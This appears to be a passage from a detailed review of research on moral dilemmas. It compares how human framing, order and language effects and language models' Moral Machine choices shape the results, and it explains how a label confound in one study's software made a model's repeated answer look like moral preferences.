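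Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or reveal different parts of preferences that people have not yet worked out. The results for gender fit a single ranking that puts equal treatment first, but those for age are harder to reconcile with one ranking unless the two samples differed a great deal.

The distinction affects any comparison with language models. A model's reply that the car should treat everyone equally matches the answer most of Bigman and Gray's respondents gave to most of their questions. But researchers who give models the website's forced choices usually exclude refusals, which removes that reply from the results.

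### From two options to four

Equal treatment lets a respondent decline to rank the groups, but somebody still dies. Researchers have also added new courses of action to the dilemmas. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of people. Di Nucci (2013) found that people were much less willing to divert the trolley when they could also sacrifice themselves. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave war dilemmas to 1,745 people, and 71% chose an intermediate option at least once.

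Choi and colleagues tested people and 15 language models on 307 dilemmas. About half come from film plots, and the rest are situations that an AI system might face. Each dilemma had one version with two options and another that added two more. One added option was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other, a reframed alternative, changed the conflict itself, for example by bringing in someone the original options left out. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

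The table shows how often each group picked one of the two additions. Random picking among four options would give 50%.

| Who chose | Additions written by people | Additions written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Many people chose an added option over the original two, and it made little difference who had written the additions. The models chose an added option twice as often when GPT-5 had written the additions. They therefore appear to stick with the original options more than people do when the additions aren't GPT-5's, and much less when they are. GPT-5's preference for its own writing can't fully explain this, because the other models showed gaps of about the same size on average.

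GPT-5 may simply have written better options. In a separate comparison, human judges generally preferred options written by models to those written by people, but participants in the choice experiment picked both kinds about equally often. Each dilemma also had added options from only one source, so differences between the two sets of dilemmas could explain some of the gap. Choi and colleagues therefore don't claim that authorship caused it.

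The instructions also influenced the models. Under the main prompt, they had to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion favors a compromise. When the researchers retested 12 models with a neutral prompt, all of them chose the added options less often, and the average fell from about 58% to 49%, roughly what random picking would produce. The researchers asked the human participants for the option they considered most appropriate, which is closer to the neutral prompt.

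Only 31 people took part in the human side of the study, in separate pools for the two versions. They were aged 19 to 34, 24 were women, and the largest national group was Korean. Five people judged each dilemma, so the four-option version produced 1,535 answers. If all of these were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. But each participant gave dozens of answers, and some people probably like compromises more than others do. If about 15 people answered the four-option version, and their individual rates of choosing the compromise had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 10 points.

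This is enough to show that these participants often chose a third or fourth option, but not to estimate how often people in general would. The comparison between human-written and GPT-5-written additions is somewhat more reliable, because a participant's general liking for compromise affects both figures. Results for single dilemmas are much less reliable. If a population splits 60 to 40 between two options, a majority of five random people will choose the less popular option about 32% of the time. Some disagreement between models and the human majority is therefore probably due to noise in the human answers.

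The findings may also not apply to crashes. In the film dilemmas about safety and security, respondents rarely chose either of the added options, perhaps because they wanted a decisive answer when someone was in danger.

### Language models with a neutral option

Forced choices can hide ties in models as well as in people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) infers models' values from forced choices between pairs of outcomes. Some models always pick "A", even after the two outcomes swap places. The paper interprets this as a way of expressing indifference and averages over both orders, so these answers count as an even split. In one example, GPT-4o always picked "A" for a certain sum of money, but switched its choice when the sum rose to $10,000 or fell to $1,000. This is consistent with indifference around the original sum. A more direct test is to let the model answer that the two outcomes are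 equal.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of an equality option on questions about the value of lives in different countries. It compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint meant equal value, with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, and the five-point scale gave significantly different results. The paper concludes that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. The human results on gender suggest a milder interpretation, that the ranking reflects a real but weak preference that appears only when equality isn't an option. Even under that interpretation, it would be misleading to report that the model values some nationalities more than others without mentioning that it couldn't choose equality.

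Models differ greatly in how often they take a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" alongside the two values they were comparing. When the models stated their preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, but Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", which may mean only that its answer depends on missing details, not that it values the two equally.

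The closest parallels to Bigman and Gray's experiment are studies of kidney allocation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked people and nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, and respondents could choose to flip a coin instead. The models rarely chose the coin flip, and people chose it significantly more often. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

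Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found the opposite with newer models. The choice was which of two patients should receive a kidney. Both had the same medical prospects, but one had previously drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked, and had since stopped. In an earlier human study, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models, 12 in 19 configurations, answered "decide randomly" in 82.6% of trials. They also rated a decision based on the past habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

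People's support for equal treatment thus depends on how the two sides differ. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents rejected distinctions based on sex and status, but a narrow majority favored law-abiding people, and about two thirds of participants in the kidney study favored the patient without the harmful habit. In both cases, the person who loses out has done something that others may hold against them. Most of the models in the kidney study treated the patients equally even when one had the harmful habit.

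Hosseini and colleagues also checked the effect of wording, much as Awad and colleagues had asked of Bigman and Gray, by retesting five models with four versions of the third option. The models chose "decide randomly" in 79.3% of trials, "leave it to chance" in 77.8% and "flip a coin" in 73.5%, but "decline to choose", which leaves the kidney unassigned, in only 59.1%. Random allocation fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 64%, when all 19 configurations answered each question in a separate conversation, without the earlier scenarios and answers.

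The standard prompt always listed the random option last and always gave the harmful habit to Patient B, so position and label may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. In a follow-up with five configurations, the researchers examined 279 responses that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose the random option. In 97% of them, the model's written explanation mentioned that responsibility and then cited fairness. This figure comes from a keyword search, so it is approximate.

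Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2025 results to the kinds of patients described. Age and general health are widely accepted grounds for allocating organs, whereas the patients in their own scenarios differed only in past behavior. This is plausible, but some pairs in the 2025 study differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models still rarely flipped a coin. The models may have treated heavy drinking as a sign of a worse medical outlook, which the 2026 scenarios ruled out. The choice of models could also matter, since only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. Testing the same models on both sets of patients would separate these explanations.

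## How scenario, wording and order move people's judgements

The equal-treatment dispute was about which options people were given. Framing can change people's answers even when the options stay the same, and psychologists had been measuring this for decades before the Moral Machine went online.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard example is the disease problem from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and two programs are available to fight it. Tversky and Kahneman described the programs to one group of students by the number of people saved and to another by the number who die.

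| Version | Certain program | Risky program | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| "Die" (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% | 78% |

The certain program is the same in both versions, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die. The risky program is also the same in both, and each program saves 200 people on average. Yet the share of students who chose the certain program was 50 percentage points lower in the "die" version.

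Tversky and Kahneman explain this by the starting point from which people count gains and losses. In the "saved" version, people start from 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain. Each additional gain counts for less, so saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. In the "die" version, people start from everyone living, so each death is a loss. Each additional loss also counts for less, so 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, and people prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths.

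The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain program would then be the better option in the first version and the worse one in the second, so the students' choices would be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, offer some evidence against this explanation. They gave academics two such problems in a row, one with each wording. Choices on the second problem were closer to an even split than when the same wording came first, but reading "200" as "at least 200" should have had the same effect in either position. The effect was also no smaller among people who claimed expertise on framing and presumably knew that the numbers were exact. This evidence isn't decisive, because seeing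 both wordings may itself have led some readers to treat the numbers as exact.

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of a moral problem. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, the average d was 0.50. For a choice between two options, that is roughly equivalent to 60% of one group and 40% of the other choosing the same option. By a standard conversion, the original disease experiment had a d of about 1.2.

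The published average is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and many results were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This suggests that weaker results went unpublished or that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. A correction that adds 93 hypothetical missing results lowers the average to 0.22, roughly 55% against 45%.

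The disease problem still shows a large framing effect. Among the 1,378 academics whose first problem Schwitzgebel and Cushman analyzed, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program in the "die" version and 32% in the "saved" version. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

The pooled average also covers a narrow range of problems. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and another 91 from variants of it. These effects therefore mainly measure how people choose between a certain rescue and a risky one.

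In a trolley problem, by contrast, both outcomes are certain, so attitudes to risk can't explain an effect of wording. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants a "kill" wording and the other half a "save" wording of the same dilemmas. People were more willing to divert the trolley when they read that this would save the five than when they read that it would kill the one.

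### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The trolley problem also has versions that differ in substance. The largest comparison comes from a "Classic" mode on the Moral Machine website, which offered three older dilemmas instead of the self-driving car scenarios. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 70,000 visitors who completed all three between June 2017 and March 2019.

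In each dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man in blue does something that will kill one person. Acting is the cost-benefit choice because it does harm for a greater good, and standing by is the rule choice because it follows the rule against killing. Visitors saw the dilemmas in random order, with drawings and text, and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?"

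| Dilemma | How the one person dies | Chose to sacrifice the one |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The man diverts the boxcar to a side track, where it hits one person | 81% |
| Loop | The same, but the side track leads back to the five, and the person's body stops the boxcar | 72% |
| Footbridge | The man pushes a large person off a bridge, and the body slows the boxcar | 51% |

The percentages are averages across countries. In every one of the 42 countries, visitors accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch dilemma and least often in the footbridge dilemma, with the loop in between. Earlier studies were often too small to establish this order. One earlier project in 19 countries found a significant difference between switch and loop in only 11 of them. The two countries where people accepted the sacrifice more often in the loop than in the switch had a median of 39 people per dilemma.

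Countries differed much more in how acceptable they found the sacrifice than in how they ranked the dilemmas. American visitors were far more willing to sacrifice the one than Chinese or Japanese visitors. Earlier comparisons had found the same, but they probably exaggerated the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the most accepting Western countries and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. The difference between loop and footbridge also varied between countries, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign that culture strongly influences judgements of the footbridge dilemma.

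They also tested a possible reason why support for sacrifice differed between countries. In societies with low relational mobility, people have few chances to replace their friends and partners, so an unpopular opinion does them more harm. Other experiments had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses sacrificing one person to save several. Sacrifice should therefore be less popular where relational mobility is low, and it was. The correlations were 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop and 0.64 for footbridge, and they held up after adjustment for individualism, income and religiosity. Most of this pattern came from the Asian countries, which were few. Among them, the 95% confidence interval for the loop correlation ran from 0.05 to 0.98.

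Like the visitors who judged the self-driving cars, these visitors were not a representative sample. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. That may partly explain why as many as half accepted pushing someone off a bridge, although acceptance of such sacrifices has also risen among younger generations. The ranking of the three dilemmas is more reliable than the percentages, because a skewed sample could reverse it only by affecting answers to some dilemmas more than others.

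In a second large project, Bago and colleagues (2022) examined the roles of personal force and intention in 45 countries. Their results were broadly consistent with those from the 42 countries, according to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*. That paper also questions Awad and colleagues' suggestion that basic cognitive processes, rather than cultural norms, best explain a universal ranking. The objection is fair, because cultures could also share a norm against using people as tools.

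The footbridge dilemma differs from the switch dilemma in two main ways: the victim's death is the means of saving the five instead of a side effect, and someone pushes the victim by hand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman separated the two with a version in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops one person into the boxcar's path, so the victim is still the means but nobody touches him. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated the switch 3.7 on average, the trapdoor 4.5 and the push 5.3. Using the victim as a means and pushing him by hand each added 0.8 points.

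### The order of the dilemmas

The same experiment measured how much each rating depended on whether the dilemma came first or second. Each participant judged the switch case and one other, either the trapdoor or the push.

| Dilemma | Average badness when shown first | When shown second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

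Order changed judgements of the switch dilemma most. People who have just condemned pushing a man to his death tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly too, perhaps because they want to be consistent. Their view of pushing changes much less after they have judged the switch. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found a similar asymmetry in 2008, according to figures that Demaree-Cotton reports. Turning the trolley was acceptable to 94% of participants who saw the switch dilemma first and to 78% of those who saw the footbridge first. For pushing the man, the figures were 46% and 48%. Petrinovich and O'Neill also found that order affected only some dilemmas, and only when the preceding ones were similar.

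In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers and found order effects of about the same size as in two comparison groups. They tested philosophers because philosophers could argue that experiments on laypeople reveal little about trained judgement, a reply that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses as the "expertise defense".

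Their later experiment was designed to give expertise the best chance of reducing order effects. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, with 921 academics from other fields. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but their order effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

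Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two dilemmas as equally bad when the switch dilemma came first, and 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethicists, so the larger difference among them could be due to chance.

Order had a less consistent effect on whether people endorsed general principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the dilemmas in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

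Some of these changes may be reasonable, since the first dilemma may remind people of a consideration that also applies to the second, such as the victim's right not to be killed. But order had just as much effect on philosophers who already know both cases well and shouldn't need the reminder.

### Judgements in a foreign language and a week later

The language of the text can also matter. Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who read a dilemma in a foreign language are more likely to make the cost-benefit choice than people who read it in their native one. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 participants and found that this foreign-language effect was small, averaging 0.23 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d.

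The effect was 0.32 in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, but there was no reliable effect in impersonal ones such as the switch (0.11) or in judgements of everyday conduct (0.12). How people answered also mattered. In impersonal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 when participants used a rating scale and only 0.05 when they chose between two options. This may be because a small shift in opinion can move a rating without changing a yes to a no.

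All these comparisons need a baseline, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to rate the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each dilemma involved sacrificing one person to save five. The dilemmas appeared in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, to make the dilemmas harder to recognize.

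The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. For the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating on the seven-point scale, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, which is more than slight wavering around the middle. More than half of the participants reversed their judgement of at least one dilemma.

Careful reconsideration between rounds seems to explain only a small part of the changes. Those who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of them. Views changed for good reasons should also have lasted, but in a third round a week later, people who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again.

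This instability doesn't always show up in the totals, so a population's answers can be much more stable than its members' answers. If 7% of people switch from yes to no and another 7% switch from no to yes, the group's percentages stay the same.

### Framing and the reliability of moral intuitions

Many philosophers test moral theories against intuitions, the judgements people make about a case without inferring them from anything else. Moral intuitionists hold that some of these judgements are justified without any supporting argument. In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the stability study and McDonald and colleagues' review, used framing effects to argue against this view. He argued that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that, in those circumstances, we are not justified in trusting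 them without independent support.

Demaree-Cotton accepts that a belief loses its justification if it is likely enough to be wrong, but replies that the existence of framing effects doesn't show how likely error is. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45% chance of error as a clear example of too high a risk. The question is then whether framing effects are large enough to bring the risk near that level.

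To estimate how many people's judgements depend on framing, Demaree-Cotton compared the percentages who made a given judgement under two frames. In one experiment, by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Among participants who first read a version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse if told to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of people would have made the same judgement in either order. Across 30 significant framing effects, the estimated share whose judgement would not have changed averaged 80%, and the lowest was 60%.

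That lowest figure came from *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), which had only 25 participants in each order. Several of the other low figures came from studies that changed the agent from "Jim" or "John" to "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is only framing, because people know more about their own motives and abilities than about a stranger's. Dilemmas may also exaggerate the problem, since framing tends to have less effect on strongly held attitudes.

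McDonald and colleagues object to using a difference between groups to infer what share of individuals change their answer. In one order of the car experiment, 12 of every 100 people denied that lying to a friend was worse, and in the other order 34 did. If the same 12 would deny it in both orders, 22 people change their answer, but if the 12 and the 34 are entirely different people, 46 do. So 22% is the smallest share consistent with the data, and the 80% average is the most favorable estimate of stability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to show both frames to the same people, and report that their own experiment of this kind strengthens the case against some moral judgements. Such experiments need a comparison group that sees the same frame twice, because some people change their answers even when the frame stays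 the same.

The estimates also measure how often people would change their answer, not how often they are wrong. If 20% of people give opposite answers under two equally common frames, each of them is right under one and wrong under the other, so framing makes about 10% of people wrong at any time. Even in the car experiment's worst case, the figure would be 23%, well below 45%. But the people who don't change their answer could all be wrong, and other irrelevant influences would add errors. So the evidence shows neither that framing alone makes typical moral intuitions as unreliable as Sinnott-Armstrong's example nor that they are 80% reliable.

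The disagreement is partly about which experiments count. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks which program people favor, not which is morally right, while McDonald and colleagues' review consists mostly of that problem and its variants. The disagreement is also about how much error is acceptable. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, a reply to a similar defense by the philosopher Joshua May, that framing would be a problem even if it affected only a minority of judgements slightly. An error rate that is harmless in a thought experiment might be too high for a doctor or a judge. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that a frame can weaken or strengthen an intuition without reversing it, which matters to philosophers who give strong intuitions more weight.

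### How large the effects are

The table compares the main results. Figures marked "about" are conversions between percentages and Cohen's d. Where the source gives only an average, the conversion assumes answers were split nearly evenly.

| What changed | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| **Presentation** | | |
| "Saved" or "die", original disease problem | 50 percentage points | about 1.2 |
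| Positive or negative wording, published average | about 20 percentage points | 0.50 |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | about 10 percentage points | 0.22 |
| Foreign or native language, average | about 10 percentage points | 0.23 |
| Switch dilemma second instead of first | 1.0 on a 7-point scale | 0.62 |
| Push dilemma second instead of first | 0.3 on a 7-point scale | 0.18 |
| **Substance** | | |
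| Trapdoor instead of switch | 0.8 on a 7-point scale | 0.50 |
| Push instead of trapdoor | 0.8 on a 7-point scale | 0.48 |
| Footbridge instead of switch, 42 countries | 30 percentage points | about 0.8 |

Changing how a dilemma is presented typically has small to moderate effects, but the largest are as big as the effects of changing what happens in the story. Moving the switch dilemma from first to second place changed its rating more than replacing the switch with a trapdoor did. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* varied both presentation and story, assigning 591 students to 12 groups that differed in the dilemma (trolley or footbridge), the wording (positive, neutral or negative) and the number of workers at risk (5 or 15). All three had significant effects, and the effect of the number depended on the dilemma.

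Presentation can also change the measured size of a moral distinction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated pushing 2.3 points worse than flipping the switch when each dilemma came first, but only 1.0 point worse when each came second. The direction of the distinction was much more stable, with only 2% of participants rating flipping the switch as worse than the trapdoor or the push.

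## The Moral Machine questions put to language models

Kazuhiro Takemoto gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to four language models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024). Takemoto later applied the same method to dozens of newer models and reported that larger ones choose more like people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that the first study's software had tied the content of the dilemmas to the answer labels, so a model that kept repeating one label could seem to have moral preferences.

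### Four models and 50,000 dilemmas

Takemoto's software follows the published procedure for generating the website's dilemmas but describes each one in words. In one example, "Case 1" has the car continue ahead and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red. In "Case 2" it swerves into a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. The prompt asks the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" as "better for autonomous driving". Takemoto then determines whom the model spared and computes the nine AMCEs with the code that Awad and colleagues published.

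As on the website, each dilemma tests one of six features, while the other three (the law, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course against swerving) also vary. Oh and Demberg's counts for the six kinds of dilemma add up to exactly 50,000, so the set contains none of the website's random dilemmas.

The four models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's Llama 2 7B. The "7B" means the model has seven billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

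| Model | Dilemmas | Valid response rate | Strongest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50,000 | 95% | More lives, humans over pets, women over men |
| GPT-4 | 10,000 | 95% | Humans over pets, more lives, legal crossers |
| PaLM 2 | 50,000 | almost 100% | Pedestrians over passengers, humans over pets, women over men |
| Llama 2 7B | 50,000 | 80% | More lives, higher status, passengers over pedestrians |

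The two OpenAI models' preferences were closest to people's overall, though GPT-4's were often stronger. Takemoto concluded that language models may make more "uncompromising" decisions than people do. PaLM 2 slightly favored smaller groups over larger ones and people of lower status over executives. Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets, and it slightly favored men over women and jaywalkers over people crossing legally. All the models except Llama 2 mildly preferred large people to fit ones, the reverse of the human preference.

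Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain some of its choices. When it had saved the smaller group, it often gave the false reason "Because this will result in the death of fewer people". It gave the same reason in fitness dilemmas, where the two groups were the same size. Takemoto suggested that the model was overgeneralizing from its training data, but the fault that Oh and Demberg later found is a simpler explanation.

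### Fifty-two models, then 75 configurations

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) covered 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. It reused the earlier study's results for four of these models and gave the others the same prompts.

GPT-4 spared humans over pets, and more lives over fewer, at least 95% of the time. Its AMCEs for both preferences were above 0.9, while the paper gives about 0.6 for people. GPT-4's preferences for legal crossers (0.6), pedestrians (0.5) and women (0.4) were also stronger than people's, but it slightly favored large people over fit ones (-0.1).

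Newer model versions were not reliably closer to human preferences. The table lists each model's distance from those preferences, a single number summarizing how far its nine AMCEs are from the human ones.

| Models, from older to newer | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
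| Llama 3 70B, 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Gemma 2B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Gemma 2 2B | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |

GPT-4 was the closest family, with versions at 0.6 to 0.8, but most versions of its successor, GPT-4o, were at 0.9 to 1.0. Some updates reversed a preference. For example, early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers over pedestrians (-0.7), but a later one favored pedestrians just as strongly (0.7).

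Size predicted distance better than age did. Among models with published parameter counts, the rank correlation between size and distance was -0.54. Open models with more than ten billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, the same as proprietary models, while the median for open models of all sizes was 1.2.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compares model size with distance from human judgments across 75 configurations, which range from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations are the same model with extended reasoning on or off, and the sizes of proprietary models are outside estimates. The best-fitting curve was a power law, in which distance is proportional to size raised to the power of -0.10. On this curve, a model ten times larger has about 21% less distance from human judgments, and halving the distance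 takes a model about a thousand times larger.

The fitted line gives a distance of about 1.4 at one billion parameters, 1.1 at ten billion, 0.9 at a hundred billion and 0.7 at a trillion. Size accounts for about half of the variation in distance (on logarithmic scales), and small models are more scattered around the line than large ones. Release date explained no further variation once the analysis included size.

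Models that write out extended reasoning before answering gave answers closer to people's than other models of the same size did. The fitted advantage shrinks with model size, from about 30% at one billion parameters to about 20% at ten billion and 9% at a hundred billion.

Takemoto describes these results as the growth of "moral judgment capabilities". That description is accurate only if a shorter distance means better, or at least more human-like, judgement.

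### What the distance measures

Suppose 75% of people spare the young, so the human AMCE for age is 0.50. A model that always spares the young has an AMCE of 1.00, and a model that chooses at random has an AMCE of zero. Both differ from the human value by 0.50, although the first always agrees with the majority and the second has no preference.

Over all nine features, a coin flip comes closer to human preferences than a model that always spares the group most people would spare in each of the six kinds of dilemma and ignores the three background features. The coin's AMCEs are all zero, so its distance is the square root of the sum of the squared human AMCEs, which is 1.07. The other model's distance is 1.65. Most of the difference comes from fitness and gender, where people are nearly evenly split, so always siding with a majority of 56% or 58% moves the model far from the human AMCE.

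The distance between coin-flip answers and human preferences depends on which human figures the studies use. The first study's chart shows the human preference for sparing the larger group when that group has four extra members, while each model's main figure averages over all differences in group size. With the rounded human figures that bin Ahmad and Takemoto print, the distance for coin flips would be about 1.1 to 1.2.

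Many of the published distances are close to the distance for random choices. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was no closer to people than a coin flip would be, but its choices were far from random. It had an AMCE of about 0.9 for humans over pets and also favored lower-status and less fit people. The distance can't distinguish a model with no preferences from one with strong preferences that only partly match people's.

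Random answers can also bring a model closer to people by this distance measure. If coin flips replace 40% of a model's answers, each of its AMCEs shrinks by 40%. Across the six features whose rounded AMCEs for GPT-4 appear above, this would cut GPT-4's distance from about 0.8 to 0.3 without changing the direction of any of its preferences.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that making models less certain with dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network, brought their Moral Machine choices significantly closer to people's. The paper suggests deliberately reducing models' confidence in morally complex cases. However, the effect may just be arithmetic, since almost any source of noise will bring an overconfident model closer to an average of people who disagree.

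### How one label can look like a moral preference

The website randomly switched the two outcomes between left and right, but Takemoto's software had no equivalent step. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), the public record of the first study, shows that one script generated the dilemmas for all four models. Oh and Demberg repeated the Llama 2 test with the published code, and their AMCEs were virtually identical to Takemoto's.

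Oh and Demberg then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 either gave no valid answer or almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all its preferences reversed. The reversal was suspicious because always answering "(B)" would have made the AMCEs zero if the dilemmas had been counterbalanced. The researchers therefore counted how often each kind of group appeared under each label.

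In the 8,342 dilemmas about number, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. A model that always answers "Case 1" therefore spares the larger group in 75% of these dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, which gives it an AMCE of 0.50 for saving more lives. This is close to the human figure of 0.51, even though the model may not have processed the description of either group.

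Oh and Demberg rewrote the script so that each kind of group was equally likely to appear under either label. In the new set, "Case 1" spares the larger group in 4,098 of 8,361 dilemmas, or 49%. The same model spares the smaller group in 51% of the new dilemmas, and its average marginal component effect (AMCE) is -0.02.

The same calculation for the other features gives the following AMCEs.

| Preference | Always "Case 1", first data | Always "Case 2", first data | Always "Case 1", balanced data | People |
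|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.50 | -0.50 | -0.02 | 0.51 |
| Humans over pets | -0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| The young over the old | -0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.50 | -0.50 | -0.01 | 0.35 |
| The fit over the large | 0.49 | -0.49 | -0.02 | 0.16 |
| Women over men | -0.49 | 0.49 | -0.01 | 0.12 |

Two of the background features were even less balanced, and only the law was balanced. By Oh and Demberg's count, passengers always had the same label in dilemmas against pedestrians, and staying on course always had the same label in dilemmas against swerving. A model that always chose the same label would therefore get an AMCE of 1.00 or -1.00 on these two features. Gemini 1.5 Flash's reversal from favoring passengers to favoring pedestrians may only reflect a switch from one label to the other.

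PaLM 2's odd preferences also fit this pattern. It favored smaller groups, lower status, large people, humans over pets, and women, and a leaning toward "Case 2" would produce all of these preferences. That would also explain why its stated reasons had so little to do with the groups. The two smaller versions of Gemma 2, at distances of about 2.0, look similar. Their AMCEs were -0.4 for more lives, 0.6 for humans over pets, and about zero for the law. Oh and Demberg retested neither PaLM 2 nor Gemma 2, so this remains an inference.

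Label bias can't explain all of Llama 2's effects. The model answered "Case 1" in 53% of its valid responses, and a 53 to 47 split unrelated to the dilemmas would produce AMCEs of only about 0.03. The larger effects must have had another source, perhaps a different leaning in each kind of dilemma.

This objection also does not apply to GPT-4's strongest results. Any general leaning toward one label pushes the AMCEs for number and species in opposite directions, so a model can be above 0.9 on both only by responding to the groups themselves. GPT-4's weaker preferences are less certain, because it chose "Case 2" in about 64% of its valid answers on the balanced data. In the first data, such a leaning would have pushed it toward women and large people, the same directions in which it differed from humans on gender and fitness.

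### The retest with balanced dilemmas

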